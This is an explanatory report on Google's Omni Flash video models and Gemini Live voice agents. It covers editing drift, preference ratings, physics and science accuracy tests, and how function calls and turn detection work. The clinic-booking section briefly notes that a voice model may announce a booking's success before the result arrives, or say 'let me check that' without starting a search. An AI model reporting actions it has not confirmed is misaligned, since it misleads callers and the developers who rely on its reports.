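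Upscaling makes a video sharper without making it more accurate. To turn 720p video into 4K, the upscaler has to fill in eight of every nine pixels. It can give brickwork a convincing texture, but it cannot determine the intended words on a blurred street sign. Users should check faces and lettering before paying for the larger version.

### What changed in 1.2 Flash

The clearest improvement in November was longer clips. Users can choose any whole number of seconds from 3 to the new limit of 15. Nangia describes 15 seconds as "native" for both generation and editing, meaning that the model makes the clip in one go. With 1.1, a 15-second video needed a first clip and an extension, and a face or the light could shift where the two joined.

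Google also promised that videos would follow references more closely. According to the announcement that Oberoi quotes, characters, props and places should show "less visual drift or morphing" as the camera moves, including in extensions and in transitions between two fixed frames. Dialogue should sound more natural and match the speaker's lips better, and users should get more control over camera moves such as drone-style flights and dramatic zoom-outs. TrustList found no independent test of Google's claims when it listed the model.

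The guide for 1.1 already described changing a video turn by turn without starting over, and the violinist demonstration used this method in May. Oberoi also presents it as a step beyond 1.1. If editing improved in 1.2, the model probably got better at preserving the parts of a video that the user didn't ask to change.

| Control | 1.1 Flash | 1.2 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New clip | 3–10 seconds | 3–15 seconds |
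| Uploaded video for editing | Up to 10 seconds | Up to 15 seconds |
| Reference images | Up to 10 on Google Cloud | 6 (TrustList) or 10 (Pletor) |
| Video references | 3 clips of up to 3 seconds | Up to 3 seconds (Google DeepMind) or 15 seconds (Pletor) |
| Transition between two fixed frames | 3–10 seconds | 3–10 seconds |
| Total length with extensions | 40 seconds | 30 seconds (TrustList) |
| Resolution | 360p, 720p; 1080p and 4K by upscaling | The same |

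### Where editing fails

According to Google DeepMind's model card, Omni can struggle with complex motion, accurate text and consistency across edits. For the June version, Google also warned developers that characters might change when the scene changed or the camera panned.

Editing in turns risks inconsistency, because each edit starts from the previous result and inherits its mistakes. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each edit has a 95% chance of preserving a small detail, such as the pattern on a scarf. The chance that the pattern survives is 86% after three edits, 74% after six and 60% after ten. Definable, an AI company that collected user reports on the first Omni Flash, found that three edits usually held up well, while later ones could subtly alter characters and surroundings. A developer who notices such changes can use an earlier version's ID to return to it and continue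 from there.

Definable also cites a test by Atlas Cloud, the company that saw "zero drift" in Google's violinist demonstration. Atlas Cloud gave Omni three out of five for keeping characters consistent over four or more shots. This test is more informative than the company's praise for a demonstration that Google selected, but a score from one vendor is still a rough measure.

Changes of camera angle can fail too. *Why does Gemini Omni Flash get physics prompts wrong in AI-generated videos?* (2026), by the video software company invideo, reports that failed attempts put objects in the wrong places relative to one another. The company looked at more than 30 clips. Simple motion was usually plausible, but complicated motion, such as several objects colliding in a chain, came out right only about half the time. Even if 30 of the clips had tested complicated motion, the true rate could easily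 be anywhere from about a third to two thirds.

Sources disagree about how well the model renders text. Google promises "correct and readable" lettering in its guide, and Google DeepMind's examples include a clip that labels an object for each letter of the alphabet. Definable advises users of the first version to leave text out entirely, because signs, labels and subtitles "degrade" badly. That advice seems too strong given Google's examples, but Google picked those examples and acknowledges the weakness in its model card. The guide suggests specifying the wording of any sign in the scene, even in the background, which at least lets the user check the result against that wording.

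## How good are Omni's videos, and do they get physics and facts right?

Omni Flash does very well when people pick the video they like better, but its videos often fail when reviewers check whether they are correct. Nearly all of this evidence comes from the first version, and 1.2 Flash may do better.

### Preference votes

Arena, formerly LMArena, is a website that rates models by visitors' blind votes. Agentpedia (2026), a site for software developers, reproduced Arena's video tables from June, soon after Arena added Omni Flash.

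| Task and date | Model (company) | Elo rating | Votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text-to-video, 10 June | Omni Flash (Google) | 1,527 ± 14 | 2,649 |
| | Seedance 2.0 (ByteDance) | 1,466 ± 8 | 34,319 |
| | HappyHorse 1.0 (Alibaba) | 1,437 ± 7 | 15,722 |
| | Veo 3.1, 1080p (Google) | 1,369 ± 11 | 18,829 |
| Image-to-video, 23 June | Seedance 2.0 | 1,474 ± 10 | 81,746 |
| | Omni Flash | 1,469 ± 11 | 5,373 |
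| | Grok Imagine 1.5 preview (xAI) | 1,466 ± 5 | 44,400 |
| Video editing, 29 June | Seedance 2.0 | 1,377 ± 12 | 3,010 |
| | Omni Flash | 1,347 ± 16 | 998 |
| | HappyHorse 1.0 | 1,308 ± 12 | 2,681 |

Omni's best result was in text-to-video, where the user supplies only a written prompt. It stood 158 points above Veo 3.1 at 1080p, and the Elo formula turns that lead into a share of votes:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−158/400)) = 0.71

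Voters should therefore prefer Omni's video in about 71% of pairs, or between 69% and 73% given the margins of error on the two ratings. Omni's lead over Seedance 2.0 was smaller, at 61 points, so voters should prefer Omni in about 59% of those pairs.

This was a big jump for Google. On 12 May, a week before Omni's launch, Arena (2026) ranked ByteDance first with 1,457 points, and Google's best model was 85 points behind.

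In image-to-video, where the model animates a picture, the top three were too close to separate. A five-point lead means winning 50.7% of votes. Seedance's lead in editing is small but looks real. It was 30 points, give or take about 20, so voters preferred Seedance's edit in 51% to 57% of pairs.

Arena marked Omni's ratings as preliminary because they were based on few votes. The ratings are also for the first version of Omni Flash. Google has since released versions 1.1 and 1.2, and ByteDance has released Seedance 2.5, so the June tables can't show which model leads in December.

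The votes don't record why people preferred a video, but Agentpedia also collected comments from people who make videos with these tools. Their impressions depended heavily on the prompt. A creator called Alpha Mom tried several models on two action scenes and ranked Seedance first and Omni second both times. In a jump from a bridge, the creator thought Omni's physics looked "clearly off" and needed seven attempts to get a usable clip, compared with four for Seedance. In a scene with an adventurer like Lara Croft, the creator thought Omni's stunts and physics worked well.

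### Google's own comparisons

Google DeepMind published no test results for Omni in May. Its model card promised them for the developer release, which came on 30 June. According to *Google pairs Nano Banana update with video API*, Google then reported three comparisons by human raters:

| Task | Test material | Omni Flash's result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text-to-video | 1,003 prompts from MovieGenBench, a public set made by Meta | First for overall preference and for following instructions |
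| Image-to-video | 355 pairs of images and text from VBench I2V | Tied for first with Grok Imagine and Kling |
| Editing | 504 examples | First for overall preference and for following instructions |

These results agree with Arena's on text-to-video but not on editing, where Arena's voters preferred Seedance. Google's raters and Arena's voters judged different clips, and Google may not have included Seedance in its comparison. On image-to-video, Google's raters put Kling level with Omni, while Arena scored Kling 3 Pro more than 100 points below Omni. Different versions of Kling could explain some of this gap, but the choice of prompts and raters probably matters too.

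Google's raters judged which videos they preferred and how well the videos followed the prompt, neither of which covers accuracy. If the prompt is for a heart pumping blood, a rater can see that the clip shows a heart and moving blood without knowing whether the blood flows in the right direction.

### Outside tests of references and keyframes

*OmniVBench* (2026), by researchers outside Google, tested reference-to-video, in which a model makes a video using material that the user supplies. It averaged scores for fidelity to the references, following the instruction and visual quality. Omni got 70.76 out of 100, almost the same as Seedance 2.0 with 70.91. Seedance 2.5 got 72.68, and Kling 3.0 Omni got 68.59. UniVideo, the research system that resembles one possible design for Omni, got 49.69.

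Omni did best at telling a story from references (75.11) and worst at copying a movement (62.25). The motion score may be low partly because the June version did not process reference videos correctly, as Google has acknowledged. Kling also scored only 64.20 for motion, so the task seems hard for other models too.

*KeyFrame-Compass* (2026) tested video models with keyframes, which are still images that should appear at particular points in a video. On 115 samples, Omni scored highest of six models for video quality (0.861) and for coordination between sound and picture. It scored only 0.483 for reproducing the keyframes, against 0.807 for Seedance 2.0 and 0.665 for Kling 3.0 Omni. Seedance came first overall because of this difference.

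Someone who saw only the finished clips might well have chosen Omni's, because a viewer can't tell from a clip that the model ignored a supplied picture. The test dates from July, a month before version 1.1 gave developers control over first and last frames, so newer versions may follow keyframes better.

### How do researchers test a video's physics?

On its Omni page, Google DeepMind says the model has "an intuitive understanding of forces like gravity, kinetic energy, and fluid dynamics". The model card goes further, saying Omni can "simulate real-world physics", but also lists complex motion as a weakness. Preference votes can't show whether these claims are true, so researchers have built tests that compare a video with an external reference.

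One approach is to film a real experiment and have the model predict how it ends. The best-known test of this kind is Physics-IQ, which *GEOPHYS* (2026) describes in detail. Physics-IQ has 396 eight-second videos, which show 66 scenarios filmed twice from each of three angles. Of these scenarios, 38 involve solid objects, 15 fluids, 8 optics, 3 heat and 2 magnetism. The model is given the first three seconds of a video, sometimes with a written description that doesn't reveal the outcome, and generates the other five.

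Software then marks the pixels where something moved in the real and the generated video. One of the main measures is the overlap between them, called intersection over union (IoU):

Spatial IoU = pixels with motion in both videos / pixels with motion in either video

Suppose a real ball and a generated ball each cross 1,000 pixels, but only 600 of those pixels are the same. Together they cross 1,400 different pixels, so the score is 600 / 1,400, or 0.43. A second measure makes the same comparison moment by moment, so a ball on the right path at the wrong time loses points. Another compares the colours of the pixels directly.

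Real experiments never repeat exactly, so the makers filmed each one twice. They scale the score by the difference between the two takes, so that 100 means a generated video matches reality as closely as a second take would. When they tested older models, including Sora and Google's VideoPoet, they found very limited physical understanding. They also found that how realistic a video looked had little to do with how accurate its physics was.

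A test that scores videos by comparing pixels could rank the models with the most accurate motion last. *RigidBench* (2026) compared eight models on solid moving objects, and the two versions of Seedance 2.0 produced the most accurate paths through space but the frames that looked least like the correct ones. Seedance 2.0 Fast had a more accurate path than each model outside the Seedance family in at least 65% of examples, but lower image similarity in at least 91%.

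*Physics-IQ Verified* (2026) fixed some of the original test's problems by improving the prompts, removing false signs of motion from the recordings and calculating results sample by sample. *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Video Pretraining for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) introduces LingBot-Video and reports that it had the best score of any open-source model on the revised test, 40.4, ahead of Nvidia's Cosmos 3 (39.5), Hunyuan Video 1.5 (33.4) and Wan 2.2 (32.2). All of these are far below the 100 that a second filming of the same scene would get. Some developers have tuned their systems for Physics-IQ, so rising scores may exaggerate progress on physics in general.

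Researchers can also do without a filmed answer and measure the generated video itself. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, designed 40 tasks around relationships that must hold whatever the scale of the picture. If someone throws a ball at 45 degrees and it lands at the height it started from, its greatest height H and its range R must satisfy

H / R = 1/4

The launch speed and the strength of gravity cancel out, so software can measure both distances in pixels. For a marble that rolls without slipping, the speed v, the rate of rotation ω and the radius r must satisfy

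v = ω × r

Google advertises Omni with a clip of a marble on a track. Viewers could use this formula to check the motion in that clip if the marble had a visible mark on its surface.

Gao and colleagues gave each video a consistency score C from 0 to 100, for whether objects persist and stay recognisable, and a physics score P on the same scale. They combined them as

S = 0.15 × C + 0.85 × P

and set P to zero whenever C fell below 80. A video with C = 80 and P = 90 gets 88.5 points, while one with C = 79 and the same physics gets 11.9. A low total can therefore mean wrong physics or just an object that flickered out of view.

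An October test of eight models, including Seedance 2.5 and MiniMax H3, used 1,280 videos. The best model averaged 57.76 out of 100, although this score isn't the percentage of physics it got right. The results show that a leading model can still fail simple experiments with pendulums, mirrors and melting ice.

The third option is to have an AI model or a person watch the video and judge it. AI judges are cheap to run but unreliable on physics. Gao and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-5.5 correctly answered 88.4% of questions about a video's objects but only 64.6% of those about its physics. People can do better, and *Cosmos 3* (2026) reports that human raters catch rare physics failures that automated tests consistently miss.

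### How good is Omni's physics?

Gao and colleagues did not test Omni, and the Physics-IQ Verified scores above are for open-source models. The best evidence on Omni's physics comes from people who judged its clips. In invideo's review, Omni handled simple motion but often failed at complicated motion.

K-Dense's *Benchmarking Google's Omni Flash for Scientific Video* reached a similar conclusion. The company had early access to the first version and gave it two out of five for physics. In one clip, a ship hit the ocean but pushed aside too little water, and the sea didn't form the cavity and upward jet that should follow. In another, a Hummer paraglided in a way K-Dense called physically impossible.

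These results suggest that Omni handles familiar movement well and unusual or complicated movement badly, though its exact level is uncertain. Omni and Seedance are close on several other tests, and no model scored above 57.76 on Gao and colleagues' exam, so Omni is unlikely to be a reliable simulator.

### Has the model learned physical rules?

Researchers disagree about what a model has learned when its videos move realistically. It may have learned something like a rule, such as that a falling object covers four times the distance in twice the time, which it could apply to objects and speeds it has never seen. Or it may recall footage of similar scenes and adapt it. Either would produce a convincing falling apple, because the internet is full of videos of falling objects.

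The case for rules got stronger in 2025, when Wiedemer, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*. They gave Veo 3 a starting image and an instruction, and found that it could do many tasks it hadn't been specifically trained for ("zero-shot"), such as tracing the outlines of objects or moving a marker through a maze. With ten attempts at each five-by-five maze, Veo 3 solved 78% and Veo 2 solved 14%. The mazes were new, so the model can't have copied the solutions from stored footage.

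This evidence has limits. A task counted as solved if one of ten attempts worked, which is a generous test of whether a model knows a rule. Google's system also uses a language model to rewrite prompts, and that model could have done some of the reasoning. When the researchers gave several of the tasks to Gemini alone, however, it could not solve them reliably. Finding a way through a maze is also a different skill from predicting a collision, so success with mazes is weak evidence that a model can predict collisions.

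The strongest evidence for recall comes from a controlled experiment in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model?* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained video models on simple simulated scenes, such as balls that rolled, collided or flew through the air. They knew exactly what the training videos contained, which outsiders don't know for Omni. The models were almost perfect at speeds and sizes within the range of the training videos. Errors were far larger outside that range, and training bigger models on more data did not fix the problem.

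The mistakes suggested that models were recalling training examples rather than applying a rule that objects keep their shape. A model trained on red balls and blue squares, for example, turned a blue ball into a blue square. It seemed to match the ball to the nearest training example, giving colour more weight than shape.

The same experiment had a more encouraging result for video companies. When the researchers increased the number of object combinations in training from 6 to 60, the share of physically abnormal videos of new combinations dropped from 67% to 10%. Omni's training data is presumably much more varied. Most requests are for new combinations of familiar things, such as a cat on a skateboard, and a model can do well at those without having learned any general physical law.

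Test scores alone can't show whether Omni gets physics right. According to *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026), models can partly solve many physics benchmarks by using surface appearance or typical patterns of motion. The paper describes two tests for models that analyze videos, both designed to make such shortcuts harder. IntPhys2 pairs possible events with impossible ones, such as an object that vanishes behind a screen. MVP pairs nearly identical videos that have opposite answers to the same question, and a model gets credit only if it answers correctly for both.

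Paired tests would also work for video generators, and Gao and colleagues already have tasks that compare pendulums. For small swings, a heavier weight leaves a pendulum's period unchanged, but a string four times as long doubles it. A model that has learned this rule should get both comparisons right, even with unusual weights and lengths that nobody has filmed, while one that relies on recall might slow down the heavy pendulum because heavy things in videos tend to move slowly.

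The evidence so far favours a position between "recall" and "intuitive understanding". Video models combine what they have seen in flexible ways, so "recall" is too dismissive if it means replaying stored clips. But their grasp of physics seems to weaken quickly outside familiar conditions, where physical laws would still hold. The question is harder to answer for Omni because Google hasn't disclosed its training data, so nobody outside the company can tell which scenes are new to it. "Intuitive understanding" is fair only in the loose sense that the results often look right.

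### Can Omni explain science correctly?

Google also claimed at the launch that Omni's videos are "grounded in Gemini's real-world knowledge". This claim is about factual accuracy rather than physics. An explainer about cell division, for example, needs the right number of chromosomes and the right order of events as well as plausible movement.

*Sci-VBench* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of knowledge. Experts wrote 1,253 prompts in 60 subjects, from astrophysics to public policy. Each prompt describes only a starting situation and what someone does, so the model has to work out what happens next. For each prompt, an expert also wrote a guide to the correct outcome and a 1-to-5 scoring scale. Because commercial models are expensive to run, the researchers tested them on a subset of 150 prompts.

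Experts rated Omni Flash 3.18 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.80 for Veo 3.1. Omni improved on Google's previous model, as the company promised, but its average was barely above the middle of the scale. Automatic scores for picture quality were nearly the same across all 16 models in the test. The models differed much more in how well they followed the prompt and whether they got the science right.

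Zhang and colleagues also found that rewriting the prompts made the videos more scientifically accurate but had little effect on whether objects stayed consistent in space and time. This matters for Omni because it seems to write a text plan before it makes a video. Gemini can use its knowledge to specify in the plan that ice floats, for instance, but the part that draws the video still has to keep the ice the same size from frame to frame.

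The company K-Dense tested Omni by writing 35 prompts on subjects such as biology, astronomy and mathematics, and trying each one once. Omni returned 34 clips. K-Dense rated 16 of them as accurate, 4 as mixed and 14 as seriously wrong.

| Prompt | Accuracy | What the clip showed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Water cycle on a whiteboard | 5/5 | Every label correct, with arrows in a complete loop |
| Burning methane | 5/5 | The right molecules and a balanced reaction |
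| Sine waves adding up to a square wave | 5/5 | The correct series, including the ripples near each jump |
| DNA unwinding | 2/5 | Identical bases paired with each other |
| Beating heart | 2/5 | Oxygen-rich blood on both sides of the heart |
| Solar system | 2/5 | Planets in the wrong order, with rings on the wrong ones |

Google DeepMind's showcase includes a prompt for a clay animation of protein folding that ends with the word "accurate". K-Dense also asked for a video about protein folding and found that the result had no basis in real biochemistry. In K-Dense's volcano clip, Omni spelled the large labels "Magma Chamber" and "Conduit" correctly but turned smaller ones into nonsense such as "Mora Claw". Short, prominent words seem to work much better than dense labels, which helps reconcile Google's promise of readable text with users' complaints.

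The test covered only 34 clips, so the true share of accurate videos could be anywhere from about 31% to 63%. An AI panel checked the clips against lists of facts, and then one person reviewed them in full. K-Dense made only one attempt at each clip, so a user who regenerates and edits could get better results. Omni 1.2 may also do better.

Even so, K-Dense found errors that someone casting a preference vote after watching two ten-second clips is unlikely to notice. It gave Omni five out of five for visual quality, and the wrong clips looked as polished as the right ones. A video of cell division first scored five for accuracy, but reviewers cut this to two after noticing that the chromosomes moving apart were still joined pairs, which should already have separated.

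In Sci-VBench, Zhang and colleagues compared scores from experts and non-experts on videos by ten older models, using a correlation in which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. When the non-experts had no guidance, the correlation was 0.83 for picture quality but only 0.68 for scientific correctness. The correlation for scientific correctness rose to 0.83 when they could read the experts' guide to the right answer. Arena's voters have no such guide, and they may not be thinking about accuracy at all, whereas the raters in the study were deliberately looking for errors.

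Voters comparing two videos pick a winner or call a tie, even if both videos are wrong. Omni could win 71% of its pairs against Veo 3.1 on explainer videos and still make a serious mistake in half of them. The same votes would give it the same Elo rating if every clip were correct.

K-Dense recommends that teachers and scientists start with a correct diagram and ask Omni to animate it. This worked for a labelled neuron and a cross-section of the Earth, where Omni largely kept the labels and layout, but a clip that started from a picture of a cell still had serious errors. K-Dense also advises adding labels afterwards with ordinary editing software and having an expert watch the whole clip, since its human reviewer found mistakes that the AI panel had missed in still frames.

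## How does Gemini Audio hold a conversation and take actions?

Gemini's live models take in a continuous stream of sound and generate the spoken replies themselves. They can also output requests for actions, such as changing a calendar, which the developer's software then carries out. Gemini 3.8 Live was Google's main model for this until December.

### One model or a chain of three

In a talk about Google DeepMind's audio models, *From Transcription to Live Music*, Schaeff (2026) contrasts two designs. The older one chains together speech recognition, a language model and speech synthesis. In the other, called "native audio", the same model processes incoming audio, reasons and generates speech.

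A chain tends to be slow because its delays add up. Suppose the recogniser needs 0.2 seconds to finish its transcript, the language model 0.6 seconds to write a first sentence, and the synthesiser 0.2 seconds to start reading it. The caller waits one second, on top of the pause the system uses to detect that they have finished. Good chains reduce this wait by transcribing while the caller is still talking and reading out the first sentence while the model writes the next. A native model has no handovers between components. Google Cloud says this unification cuts delay dramatically, which is plausible, but Schaeff's talk has no figures that compare the two designs.

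A native model can also use tone of voice, which Google Cloud suggests could help a support agent calm an angry caller. But access to tone doesn't guarantee a correct reading. Schaeff had Gemini 3 Flash, a general-purpose model, label the emotion in a recording of him speaking several languages. It labeled his French apology neutral, after labeling the French sad and his German angry in earlier attempts.

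Chains are easier to inspect because developers can read exactly what went into the language model and what came out. They can also block a bad reply before anyone hears it. Gemini's live models can supply transcripts of both sides of a call too, but Schaeff notes that these are outputs and don't drive the conversation. Google Cloud's *Gemini Live API overview* calls this kind of transcription a "side channel". The transcript could therefore read "Tuesday" when the model acted on "Thursday", and a developer investigating the mistake would have no text showing what the model heard. A business that needs a written record of every step may be better off with a chain, even if its calls feel slower.

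### One exchange on Gemini 3.8 Live

A developer's app opens a WebSocket, a connection that stays open so both sides can send data at any time. The app first sends its settings, including a voice, general instructions and a list of functions the model may request. Then it streams audio from the microphone.

The Live API's native audio input format uses 16,000 16-bit measurements of the sound wave per second, or 32,000 bytes a second. An app can also send text, and pictures from a camera or a shared screen. In Schaeff's demonstration, 3.1 Flash Live correctly described his Gemini shirt and backwards hat. The API accepts at most one picture a second, so the model can miss a quick gesture.

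The server detects when the caller has finished by using voice activity detection (VAD), which separates speech from silence, and ends the turn after a long enough pause. According to Google's *Live API capabilities guide*, the default pause is about 0.8 seconds. A setting of 0.1 or 0.2 seconds may cut a sentence like "Could you move it to… Tuesday?" in two, and the model handles each fragment separately and understands both less well. A two-second setting makes every reply feel late. Google recommends 0.5 to 0.8 seconds. Developers can shorten the wait by having the app detect the end of speech itself and signal the server, which keeps its own detector as a backup.

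VAD also has to catch the start of speech. It needs a moment of sound before it triggers, so the server adds a little audio from just before the trigger. Otherwise, the first syllable can be lost.

Next the model reasons and, if necessary, requests a function call. Google describes the reasoning in 3.8 Live as "interleaved", which usually means a model alternates short stretches of reasoning with speech or function calls. Developers can't adjust how much the model reasons. The model sends its spoken reply in pieces, which the app plays in order. The audio has 24,000 samples per second.

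If the caller interrupts, the server cancels the rest of the reply and tells the app, which has to stop playing and discard any queued audio. The session's history keeps everything the server had already sent, including speech the caller never heard. For example, if the app has received eight seconds of speech but played only three, the other five are still in the history. If the new appointment time was in those five seconds, the model may carry on as if the caller knew it.

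Both 3.8 models accept up to 128,000 tokens of input and produce up to 64,000 tokens of output, according to Google DeepMind's *Live dialogue* page. At about 32 tokens per second of audio, the rate Google Cloud uses elsewhere, the input limit would hold a little over an hour of sound. By default, sessions are limited to 15 minutes for audio alone and two minutes with video, but developers can extend them. Google's guide lists 99 supported languages, while Google Cloud's overview gives 24, so a business should check that the platform it plans to use supports its language.

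### Moving an appointment

Function calling connects the conversation to other software. Suppose a patient phones a dental clinic to move a cleaning from Thursday 10 December to Tuesday 15 December at 3:15 p.m. The clinic's developer has described three functions to the model, one that finds an appointment, one that lists free times and one that moves a booking. Each description gives the function's name, its purpose and the details it needs.

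The model asks for the patient's date of birth and requests the first function. The clinic's software finds the booking and returns its number, A-4471. After a second request has confirmed that 3:15 is free, the model reads the change back to the patient. She agrees, and the model produces this:

```
{
  "id": "call-3",
  "name": "move_appointment",
  "args": {
    "appointment_id": "A-4471",
    "new_start": "2026-12-15T15:15"
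  }
}
```

Nothing in the calendar has changed yet, because the model has only written a request. The clinic's software now checks it, makes the change and returns a result with the same ID:

```
{
  "id": "call-3",
  "name": "move_appointment",
  "response": {
    "status": "moved",
    "new_start": "2026-12-15T15:15"
  }
}
```

The model then tells the patient that she has a new time. An error could enter at any stage.

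| Stage | Possible error | A check that could catch it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hearing | "Three fifteen" becomes "three fifty" | The model reads back the day, date and time |
| Finding the booking | Two patients have the same name | The software also requires a date of birth |
| Writing the request | "Next Tuesday" becomes the wrong date | The request includes the weekday, and the software rejects a mismatch |
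| Changing the calendar | Another patient has just taken the slot | The software checks again at the moment of booking |
| Reporting | The model announces success too early | The model waits for the result |

The model depends on what the software returns. Google's *Tool use with Live API*, a guide for an older model, includes a sample program in which a user asks to turn on the lights. The program always returns "ok", although it doesn't control any lights. That is fine for a demonstration, but if a clinic's software returned "ok" before saving an appointment change, patients could arrive at the wrong time.

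The last error in the table depends on a setting. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live always stopped and waited for a function's result. By default, 3.8 Live runs functions in the background and keeps talking, so a caller can ask about parking while the software searches for free times. The developer can have the model announce the result as soon as it arrives, wait for a gap in the conversation or keep it for later. Google Cloud's *Asynchronous function calling with Gemini Live API* recommends background calls for looking things up, and a "blocking" setting for payments, bookings and other actions that are hard to undo. With that setting, the model can't confirm a booking before it knows the outcome.

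Blocking can also go wrong. If the patient says "Hello?" while the model is waiting, the server cancels the function call, but the clinic's software may already have moved the appointment, and cancelling the call doesn't move it back. The model might then make the request again. Google Cloud therefore tells developers to make their software idempotent, meaning that a repeated request has no further effect. For example, "Move A-4471 to 15:15 on 15 December" is safe to repeat, but repeating "Move A-4471 one hour later" would move the booking by another hour.

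Background calls can also produce duplicates. Google Cloud says the chance is small and suggests that the software ignore a duplicate while the original is still running. It also suggests having the model say something like "I'm booking your ticket now, please wait", because callers who hear nothing tend to ask whether anyone is there, and those questions can trigger duplicates.

### Why better answers take longer

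Reasoning takes time because the model generates extra tokens before it answers. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live let developers choose how much it reasoned. The Decoder's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live is Google's most natural-sounding AI voice model yet* gives results from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, on Big Bench Audio, a test with 1,000 recordings.

| Thinking level | Correct answers | Response time |
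| --- | --- | --- |
| High | 95.9% | 2.98 seconds |
| Minimal | 70.5% | 0.96 seconds |

Responding two seconds later cut the error rate from 29.5% to 4.1%. The delay makes sense when a caller asks which of two insurance plans covers a crown, but not when the question is "Are you open on Saturday?" People normally answer each other in a fraction of a second, and three seconds of silence on the phone can sound like a dropped call.

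Google made "minimal" the default setting for 3.1 Flash Live to keep delays short. The model is faster but much weaker on this setting than on "high", which produced the scores Google advertised.

Response times also depend on which part of the wait the tester counts. Gemini 4 Live reportedly starts to speak after 0.39 seconds, which is shorter than the 0.8-second pause that ends a turn by default on 3.8 Live. Either the figure excludes that pause or the new model detects the end of a turn differently. Callers experience the whole wait, so developers should time it from the caller's last word.

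### What Extended Thinking adds

Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking reasons in the background while it talks. Google recommends it for harder problems with several steps, and ordinary 3.8 Live for most quick voice agents. Developers can set the reasoning level to low, medium or high, but not minimal.

Extended Thinking lets the model speak before it has finished reasoning. Suppose a patient wants three appointments with two dentists, all before her insurance runs out and none on a school day. A model that finished reasoning first might leave her in silence for several seconds. Extended Thinking can first acknowledge the request with a phrase such as "let me check that" (Wheatley, 2026, *Google's new speech model Gemini 3.8 Live supports real-time reasoning*). It then keeps working, updates her on its progress, and gives the answer when it has one.

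Normally, the developer's app knows the model has finished when it receives a message that the model's turn is complete. With Extended Thinking, the turn can be complete while the model is still reasoning, so the app has to check a separate status, which is either "in progress" or "idle". An app that ignored this status might hang up after the model says "let me check that".

The filler phrase, such as "let me check that", shortens the silence but not the wait for an answer. A test that times only the first sound would record it as a very fast response. The model can also say the phrase without requesting any function, so it doesn't prove that a search has started. Developers can ask for summaries of the model's reasoning to help with debugging, but the log of function calls is better evidence of what the system did.

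Google Cloud recommends blocking calls for bookings, but Extended Thinking supports only background calls, so the model can keep talking before it receives the result of a booking. A clinic could use Extended Thinking to work out the schedule and ordinary 3.8 Live to make the final change. Or the model could only reserve a slot, and the clinic's software could confirm it by text message.

### What the benchmarks measure

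Google used three main tests for 3.1 Flash Live in March, and they cover quite different abilities.

ComplexFuncBench Audio tests function calling through a series of travel-booking requests in which later requests depend on the results of earlier ones, much as the clinic's software needs a booking number before it can move a booking. According to Google DeepMind's model card for 3.1 Flash Live, Google made the test by converting an existing benchmark's written prompts into synthetic speech, and ran it itself. 3.1 Flash Live scored 90.8%, up from 71.5% for its December 2025 predecessor. Google compared it only with its own older models. Synthetic speech is also likely to be easier to understand than a caller on a bad line who changes their mind.

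Artificial Analysis ran Big Bench Audio, which has one question per recording. The model card describes it as a broad test of listening skills, such as identifying accents and recognising sounds, but labels its chart of the results "Speech Reasoning". That label fits the benchmark's name better, since the original BIG-Bench is a collection of written problems for language models. The scores probably reflect reasoning about spoken questions more than the ability to identify accents.

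Audio MultiChallenge comes from Scale AI, which sells training data and tests for AI models. It uses longer conversations and checks whether a model follows instructions, remembers what came earlier, stays consistent and copes when speakers correct themselves. Wu and Ding wrote that 3.1 Flash Live "leads" this test with 36.1%. Its score was the highest of the seven in the model card's chart, but only 1.4 points above that of OpenAI's GPT-Realtime 1.5.

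| Test | 3.1 Flash Live, high thinking | 3.1 Flash Live, minimal thinking | 3.8 Live Extended Thinking | Rivals in March 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ComplexFuncBench Audio | 90.8% | – | – | – |
| Big Bench Audio | 95.9% | 70.5% | 97.7% | Step-Audio R1.1 97.0%, Grok Voice Agent 92.9%, GPT-Realtime 1.5 81.1% |
| Audio MultiChallenge | 36.1% | 26.8% | – | GPT-Realtime 1.5 34.7%, Qwen3 Omni 24.3% |

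The 3.8 score comes from Wheatley's report on the launch, which has no 3.8 results for the other two tests. Scores on Big Bench Audio have little room left to improve. Extended Thinking's 97.7% is only 0.7 percentage points above Step-Audio's score from March, and a gap that small could be due to chance.

The same model with the same setting scored 95.9% on Big Bench Audio and 36.1% on Audio MultiChallenge. A call from a patient who says "Tuesday, no, sorry, Wednesday, if the dentist is in" is much more like Audio MultiChallenge, so the low scores on that test are a better guide to what can go wrong in a phone call than the high scores for answering one clear question.

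The best comparison with current rivals is Artificial Analysis's Speech to Speech Quality Index. Wheatley reports that Extended Thinking set a new high of 82.6, ahead of GPT-Live-1-Astra and Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0, but doesn't give their scores. Ordinary 3.8 Live came second in another comparison, Speech Agent Arena, and first on EVA-Bench, a test by the business software company ServiceNow. All these rankings predate Gemini 4 Live. Schaeff, who works for Google DeepMind, warned his audience in April against relying too heavily on audio benchmarks.

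### How reliably do voice agents finish a task?

Extended Thinking scored 68.6% on τ-Voice and 35.1% on its banking version. In these tests, which belong to the τ-bench family, software plays a customer with a problem, and the agent must solve it using a company's tools and following its rules. They resemble the clinic's phone line much more than a spoken quiz does. Wheatley relays the scores from Google's launch and doesn't say who ran the tests, so the results may not be independent.

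If the scores carry over to real calls, roughly one task in three would fail, and about two in three in banking. Long tasks are hard because mistakes accumulate, as they do over a series of Omni edits. If a task has six steps that all have to go right, a success rate of 94% per step gives

0.94⁶ = 0.69

or about the τ-Voice score, and 84% per step gives 0.35, about the banking score. Real tasks don't divide so neatly, and agents sometimes recover from a mistake, but the sum shows how a model can do well at each step and still fail often.

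There is little public evidence from real calls. On Google's developer forum, one developer with a voice app in production described moving from Gemini 2.5 to 3.1 Flash Live. The older model had dropped connections mid-session, made mistakes in transcribing longer speech, and been unreliable at taking turns and following instructions. The team suspected its own audio connection and spent about three weeks exploring a different one, but moving off 2.5 was what finally helped. This is a single account with no count of failed calls, and Google has since replaced these models. Still, it shows that some failures have nothing to do with reasoning. If the connection drops just after a patient says "yes, please move it", she doesn't know whether she has an appointment.

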